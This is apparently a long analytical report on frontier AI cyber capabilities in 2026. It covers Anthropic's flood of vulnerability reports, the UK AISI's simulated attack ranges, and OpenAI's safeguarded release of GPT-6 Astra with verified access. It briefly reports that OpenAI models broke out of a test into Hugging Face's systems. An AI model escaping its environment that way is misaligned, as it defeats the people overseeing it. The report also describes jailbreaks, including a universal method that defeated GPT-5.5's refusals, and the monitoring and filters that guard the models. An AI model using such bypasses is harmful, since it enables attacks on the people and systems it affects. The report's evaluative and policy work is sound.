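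Anthropic has responded in part by moving the checking to the maintainers. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that asked for everything. The dashboard's total for direct reports was lower in November because Anthropic had found that many reports duplicated its own earlier ones and stopped counting them, although maintainers had still received them. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws.

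Stenberg writes that false AI-generated reports to curl have almost disappeared since the spring, and that the harder challenge now is a flood of mostly accurate ones. Many describe sequences of options that no real user would choose, but each report still runs to hundreds of lines that someone has to read. Stenberg can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because a researcher can appeal and have someone else issue the CVE record.

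Since 26 October, curl has therefore asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, and describes the policy as a survival measure. He writes that the key maintainers are close to the limit of what they can manage.

In August, Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which provides $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that patch open-source software, automate parts of that work or redesign projects to resist whole classes of attack. The credits will reduce maintainers' work if Claude can sort reports and write fixes that need little correction, but they don't pay for the time people spend checking the results. In the curl batch, some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out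 the fix.

### Does faster discovery make software safer?

A flaw that nobody knows about does no harm, so finding thousands more than anyone can fix could make software less safe. A long list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Repairs carry a risk too. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers with AI tools immediately search for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes, and attackers can do the same. A maintainer who spends the week on trivial reports may also get to a serious one late.

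Anthropic replies that attackers will soon find these flaws anyway. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Some evidence supports this argument. Other frontier models that Cloudflare ran in its harness found a fair number of the same bugs, although they usually could not combine the bugs into a working attack. Garrity identified 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so other people had evidently found at least some of them independently.

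The reply is a good argument for searching for flaws, but not for searching with no limit on speed. A head start over attackers protects users from a flaw only if someone fixes it and users install the fix before attackers catch up. No one has yet reviewed tens of thousands of the candidate flaws, so finding them has not yet made anyone safer.

So far, few attackers seem to have used the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to the company in 2026 and knows of attacks using two of them. That is reassuring about the danger of publishing these flaws, but it also raises doubts about how useful they would have been to attackers. The count excludes flaws that are still private and any attacks that went unnoticed.

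The balance depends on who receives the findings. Firefox users are very probably safer, because Mozilla could repair 271 flaws and deliver the fixes in a single update. For an overloaded volunteer project, a report of one confirmed severe flaw with a tested patch is more useful than dozens of minor reports, which can delay more important repairs. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. By November, its list of candidate flaws was still growing much faster than the number of repairs.

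### What a buyer should ask for

Anthropic's 94.2% figure comes from other people's code, and a company that buys a scanning tool needs error rates for its own code. It can run a trial and record how many reports its engineers accept as vulnerabilities, how many are duplicates, and how often the engineers agree with the severity rating. Given Cloudflare's experience, it should keep separate figures for each programming language. To estimate how many flaws the tool misses, the company can scan an old version of its private code that contains flaws it has since fixed, and count how many of them the tool finds. Public code is less suitable for this test because the model may have seen the fixes during training. The company should repeat the trial when the supplier changes the model.

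A proposed fix needs its own tests, which should show that the exploit no longer works and that everything else still does. One report to curl had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Someone must also be responsible for accepting each patch. Anthropic promises that nothing ships from *Claude Security* without the customer's approval, but approval means little if a tired engineer accepts 200 patches without checking them carefully. The buyer should name a person for each system who understands the code and has the time and authority to refuse a patch. The number of patches those people can properly review in a week sets a sensible limit on how much to scan.

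## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models before and after release, including how much of a cyberattack they can carry out without human help. Project Glasswing's vulnerability counts don't measure this, because an intruder who has found one flaw still has to get from there to something worth stealing. AISI therefore puts models into a cyber range that simulates a whole company network and gives them a goal. In April 2026, the best model got through AISI's first such network in three of ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI reported that two newer models had got through a better-defended network in every completed attempt.

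### Why AISI moved beyond puzzles

When AISI began tracking cyber skills in 2023, it questioned models in a chat window. It then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". These are easy to mark, since the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. No model could finish AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That success rate leaves little room for the puzzles to measure further improvement.

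Puzzles also test one skill at a time. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) argue that puzzles miss what an attack on a large network requires, such as keeping track of what has happened so far and recovering from mistakes. To take an invented example, if an attack has 32 steps and any mistake ends it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 19% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 72%. A gain in reliability that hardly shows in puzzle scores can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. In real attempts the model can try a step again, so its ability to recover from mistakes matters a great deal.

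The security firm Irregular similarly reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. However, the failures it describes suggest that these tests overestimate the risk, since a model that can do the parts but not the whole is less dangerous than its scores indicate.

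Ranges are now used outside government too. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides an open set of them. In its tests, frontier systems could already make progress through networks resembling a company's. SpecterOps, the security firm that helped AISI build its ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios in its *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

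AISI's first range for a company network, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended business. The model has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. Its designers built in a 32-step route to the data, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A run counts as solved only if the model completes the entire route. AISI also records how far each failed run got, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones for measuring this.

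Cooling Tower is shorter, with seven steps, and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. A model has to get through ordinary office IT before it can reach the industrial part.

Each run on either range had a budget of 100 million tokens, twice what AISI allows for an expert puzzle and 40 times what it allows for the easiest ones. This is more text than a model can process at once, so the software around it condenses earlier work during the run. Folkerts and colleagues compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A model that fails within this budget might therefore succeed with a larger one.

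In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office IT systems there, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that AISI's first results came from an early internal version, and that Anthropic gave the much stronger later version to Project Glasswing's partners. For several weeks, the best public evidence about the partners' model therefore came from tests of a weaker one.

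Both ranges lacked active defenders and many common security tools. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say how the model would perform against well-defended systems.

### What ten runs can show

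Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, which is the share of runs it would solve if AISI could repeat the test indefinitely. A model with six successes is therefore not necessarily twice as good as one with three. A 95% confidence interval measures the uncertainty in the estimate.

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval extends from roughly 7% to 65%. It excludes lower rates because, at a true rate of 7%, the model would succeed in three or more of ten runs only about one time in 40. It excludes higher rates because, at 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. The same method gives roughly 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10 runs. The two intervals overlap between 26% and 65%, and a single true rate of 45% could easily have produced both results.

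An overlap does not by itself rule out a real difference, but comparing the two results directly is also inconclusive. The later version solved six of its ten runs and the earlier version solved three of its ten. If the two were equally good and solved nine runs between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. The later version also finished Cooling Tower, and Epoch AI found it clearly stronger on other tests, which is better evidence that it had improved.

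Small differences between companies' models deserve the same caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs by AISI's later count, after gentic.news had reported 2 of 10. That difference of one run is ten percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in either figure.

Printing the interval beside the score helps readers see this. AISI's chart for The Last Ones shades the area between the best and worst runs, which shows how the runs varied but doesn't estimate the true rate. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, does show 95% intervals for a test in which models build exploits for vulnerabilities they already know about.

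### Zero Energy

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy for the strongest models that the results would not distinguish between them. It built its next, harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure.

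The main change was that nobody planted a route through the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the purpose as testing whether a model can find and use a way through a network that experts have designed and reviewed for security. Without a planted route, the designers could not be sure that a solution existed, so a model that failed might have been attempting something impossible.

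*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report. The network is divided into separate corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative tasks, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for malicious activity on the machines. A model starts on a computer connected to the network, without any login details. It must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and a run counts as solved when it obtains one particular administrator credential. AISI told the models the goal but nothing about how to reach it.

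GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

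| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

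A dozen runs are enough to establish a difference this large. A model with a true success rate of 72%, the bottom of GPT-6 Astra's interval, would fail four times in a row less than 1% of the time. But the intervals cover only chance variation between runs on the same network. A margin of error for a different company's network can't be calculated from twelve successes on Zero Energy, or from more runs on the same range.

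The median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Headlines mostly reported its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but, as Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building one. It does not show how the model compares with a human attacker.

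AISI also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, also describes AISI as surprised.

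### The conditions behind the result

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards that are on for the public.

The network's security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. The runs do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access once noticed, or do lasting damage. This may be the most important limit, since a median attack of 15 or 42 hours could give an alert security team plenty of time to act. The research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests of this kind should include active defenders. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

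Because of a configuration mistake, the models also started closer to the goal than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but AISI treats this as assumed compromise, as if an attacker were already partly inside. Zero Energy therefore tests moving through a network much better than it tests getting into one. The next version will test the two separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

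Other conditions made the network easier to attack than a carefully run real one. AISI turned off a group of built-in Windows protections because they worked badly with the simulation software. The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in separate tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's result, since "hardened" covers many degrees of protection and Zero Energy lacked some protections.

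The network's small size could have hindered the models by offering fewer ways in than most company networks, or helped them by leaving less to search. It had no cloud services, real users or old equipment, and AISI acknowledges that a network entirely on a company's own premises is now unusual. An employee who clicks on a malicious link could make a real company easier to attack, while a cloud provider's security team could make it harder. The goal was also narrow, since a criminal who wants to disrupt a business or demand a ransom has more to do after gaining control.

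Having no internet access held the models back, because they could not look anything up or download other people's tools. Larger budgets, better software around the model or a person steering it could also have improved the results, so AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". In 2026, AI agents under test acted on real systems, and AISI paused its riskiest tests in August and resumed most of them by October.

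Both successful models came from OpenAI, so the range does not yet allow a comparison between companies. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models on the range. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which may differ from the version on sale.

### From capability to risk

AISI's runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and a foothold inside, could reliably take over one small, fairly well-protected network that nobody was monitoring, at a typical cost of $168. AISI says the runs also support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's risk framework. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

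The risk from the product on sale depends on many factors that the range leaves out, including how many people would try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards would stop them, whether their targets resemble Zero Energy, and how quickly the victims would respond. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, but neither that figure nor AISI's can be converted into a number of successful attacks. AISI also did not run an uplift study, which would measure how much the models help a human attacker.

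Testing without safeguards is still useful because safeguards can fail and approved customers get looser ones. If a model cannot get through even a weakly defended network, its developer can base much of the safety case on the argument that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm this way, so the quality of its safeguards matters less. AISI's results make that argument very hard to sustain for the Astra models. A safety case for either model has to rely mainly on how well its safeguards work and on who receives a version with fewer of them.

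## The release of GPT-6 Astra and access for verified users

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than four weeks after announcing that it would delay the model because of its hacking ability. In that time, the company became more certain that Astra could do serious damage if misused. It went ahead because its rules allow the release of a dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough, and it limited the most sensitive security functions to users it had verified.

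### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. It covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level in any of these areas until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to use, and top management decides.

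A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can produce the new kind of attack described above from only a general goal. It also reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. The High threshold is lower and depends on how far a model automates cyber work. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, reached High. OpenAI found that it could discover vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself.

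*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warns that AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. A model that let a skilled criminal work ten times faster but still needed their guidance might not clearly meet either threshold.

### From delay to release

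On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's actions as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier AI company had previously committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

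Earlier in the summer, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in led OpenAI to pause some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

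On 1 September, OpenAI said that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. A small group of testers would get the advanced security functions first, followed by other verified defenders. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with its full safeguards on to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for defenders. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to all paying ChatGPT customers and to developers within days. This version would review code for flaws and write patches, but it would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is usable. Defenders would get looser safeguards some weeks later.

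Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The resemblance is limited, because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, while OpenAI planned to give its selected organisations a head start of only days.

Between the delay and the release, OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra's abilities from "possibly Critical" to "Critical", so the case for release depended entirely on safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, extended its monitoring to customers' agents and tightened security around the model's parameters. Outsiders can't tell how much of this the delay made possible. OpenAI attributes some of the improvements to long-running work, which must have begun before August.

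### Evidence for the Critical rating

The company's most quoted result is a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must build an exploit. It earns partial credit for each of 16 steps towards running its own code on the target, and full credit if it succeeds in any of five attempts.

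OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, warns that memory may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different V8 flaw that it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

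| Test, with safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber, all 226 tasks | 15% | 38% |
| – hard tasks | 17% | 39% |
| – elite tasks | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The original benchmark gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of full code execution, so the drop from 100% to 39% does not measure the effect of memory alone. Comparing the two models on recent flaws is more informative, and Astra's lead there is much larger than on the original test.

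FrontierCyber comes from Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to evaluate Astra before release. Its tasks use current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The biggest gain was on easy tasks, where the share solved rose from 14% to 63%. Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. It also successfully attacked a common browser, but with the sandbox turned off.

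OpenAI's own experts also reported tests in which they gave Astra a goal, the source code and up to 64 copies of itself to work in parallel. They could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's sandbox, though the experts later found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI is withholding the products' names because some installations may remain unpatched.

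The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes only two in detail. Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. The published evidence therefore supports "may well be Critical" more clearly than "is Critical", although the AI Security Institute's later tests on Zero Energy made the rating more convincing. If OpenAI's September rating was wrong, it was probably too cautious, since the higher rating meant more work and a delay for the company.

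### Refusals and repeated attempts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's trained refusals. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cybersecurity was still Astra's weakest category, as its refusal rates on biology and violence ranged from 94.7% to 98.3%.

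The prompts target older models' weaknesses, so those models do worse on them than they would in ordinary use. Astra might likewise do worse against jailbreaks written specifically for it. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training, which reduces the chance that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of attempts succeed. If someone tries ten times, and each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 59%, which matches GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate only by coincidence. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead gives a chance between 44% and 71%. After thirty attempts at the 91.5% rate, the chance would be 93%.

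Even a high refusal rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying, so companies also monitor accounts. Each attempt gives them another chance to notice the attacker. If a user repeatedly tries to build exploits, OpenAI may review the account, make Astra's refusals stricter for it, invite the user to apply for verified access, or ban the account.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. If 8.5% of prompts always work and the rest never do, someone who sends the same failed prompt ten times gains nothing. But attackers learn from refusals and change their approach. A single method can also work on many requests. The AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.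 Once someone finds such a method, the chance of success on the next request is close to 100%, both for them and for anyone they share it with.

The refusal test also covers only the model, but the product has filters that check the conversation too. For riskier uses, software monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content, the software pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. An attacker has to get past all of these safeguards, usually more than once, because a serious attack needs many useful answers.

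OpenAI hired four private firms to attack the whole system, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company then tried to block them. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

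### How a defender gets verified access

OpenAI started its scheme for verified security users in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", could come from a maintainer who wants to fix the code or from a thief who has stolen it. OpenAI therefore considers the user's identity as well as the request.

An individual applies by verifying their identity, and an organisation can apply for its whole team. Applicants confirm in legally binding statements that their work is authorised, and OpenAI limits them to approved uses. Since 1 September, individual users have also had to secure their accounts with a physical security key. Otherwise, a criminal could bypass the identity check by stealing a verified user's password.

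The programme is now called Daybreak as well as Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels, Blue and Red, in August. OpenAI compared them on requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login.

| Access | Safeguards | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.6 Sol | Filters and trained refusals | 1.5% |
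| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Trained refusals, without the cyber filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | A separate model trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Blue access helps more with the less extreme work that most defenders do than with the advanced requests in the table's test. It raises Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for requests for proof-of-concept exploits, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for authorised practice attacks. Astra still completes only 3.5% of the advanced requests.

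OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what an earlier version of the scheme allowed. When a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to check which versions are affected. For a verified user, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, agrees to do so.

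For that last step, OpenAI needs to know both who the user is and whether they have permission to attack that website. A passport check cannot establish permission. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access depends on greater confidence about the systems users target. It still prohibits stealing login details, spreading malicious software and attacking other people's systems, and it keeps monitoring verified users. Its threat model includes verified accounts taken over by criminals and approved users who go beyond their permitted work.

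Monitoring has to fit with customers' privacy agreements. Some businesses have contracts under which OpenAI does not retain their data, and OpenAI says it cannot always give them a detailed explanation when its monitor stops a task. A company investigating a suspicious session might then have to rely on its own records.

### One model, two products

Anthropic offers the same underlying model with different safeguards as Fable 5.2, for the public, and Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations. Security teams apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program and researchers through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is developing a way to run these checks on data that stays with the customer. Until that is ready, eligible security customers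 can keep any existing agreement under which Anthropic retains none of their data.

Fable's safeguards reduce its performance only slightly in at least one field. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. In the same comparison, Anthropic gives only Mythos scores for cybersecurity and protein design, where the safeguards should have a larger effect, so buyers cannot see how much they reduce Fable's performance there.

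Product names no longer show exactly which capabilities each user can access. Security teams can now also apply for advanced cyber functions on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, much as Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on a general-purpose OpenAI model. Daybreak Red instead gives users a separately trained model, which needs its own evaluation. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High, the same rating as the model it is based on.

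OpenAI reports that its more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did not always outperform its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did better at finding flaws and writing them up, because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit on the number of steps, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task. A security team may therefore need Red access only for work that the general model refuses.

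### Access for the life sciences

OpenAI rates Astra High in biology and chemistry. At that level, OpenAI is mainly concerned about novices trying to produce a known biological weapon, and it assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of their main obstacles. Astra fully answered 55.8% of a set of difficult questions about problems in virology experiments, while 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI calls the High rating a precaution and notes that studies in real laboratories might change it.

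*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports such a study, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A model that can identify what went wrong in an experiment may therefore still not enable a beginner to carry one out.

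The trial is an uplift study, so it is better evidence about the risk from novices than any question-and-answer score. But a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and the models it used were more than a year older than Astra. It also provides no evidence about trained scientists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a model's ideas. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology concerns experts developing new threats. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional mark on each of the company's four current tests for that level.

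OpenAI's verified access scheme for biology accepts only organisations, and in this respect it is stricter than verified access in cybersecurity. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and to show that the research fits the institution's purpose. The terms call for ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by staff and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can end access at any time without a refund.

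In return, researchers can get help that is unavailable in the standard product, such as advice on a failed experiment with a respiratory virus. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics and public health work. OpenAI offers a more specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a separate application.

Researchers outside the scheme may notice the stronger safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. At that rate, a laboratory that sends a model hundreds of questions a week could be interrupted every day.

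### The cost to defenders

Security teams had complained about refusals before Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. During the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's models had caused, responders were unable to use frontier models, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine. He thinks Daybreak Blue closes this gap.

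Before the launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. They might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Verified access helps only people who already have it when an attack begins, so a team that expects to need it should apply beforehand.

Small organisations face a higher barrier. A large bank can assign staff to the application, account security and oversight, but two volunteers who maintain a library the bank uses may not have time, even though Project Glasswing found many flaws in this kind of software. OpenAI accepts individual applicants in cybersecurity. According to SiliconANGLE, it also promised Daybreak participants $1 billion in usage credits, but these don't help applicants still waiting for approval.

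OpenAI lets security suppliers such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM build the Daybreak models into their products and services. A small clinic can therefore benefit from a restricted model without applying for access, but it then depends on the supplier's prices and priorities.

These costs are easier to justify if the restrictions actually keep attackers from comparable tools, which depends on what other models they can use.

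### Who decides what is safe enough

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and then judged them sufficient. The full report behind that judgement is confidential, partly because it contains information that could help attackers. OpenAI also had a strong commercial interest in releasing the model, which it was about to advertise as the most intelligent in the world.

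*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August, as Astra approached the framework's highest threshold. A revision may well be sensible, since much of the document dates from 2023, but a company that can change its rules when they begin to restrict it is less constrained than one that must answer to an outside body. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a related dispute, in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

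The Astra decision counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. The company gave its own model the least convenient rating, announced this before release and accepted a delay. Irregular, SecureBio and the AI Security Institute all tested the model before launch, and OpenAI published unflattering results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that in November the company began letting outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside it to assess its models and safeguards. This gives outsiders more to examine, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

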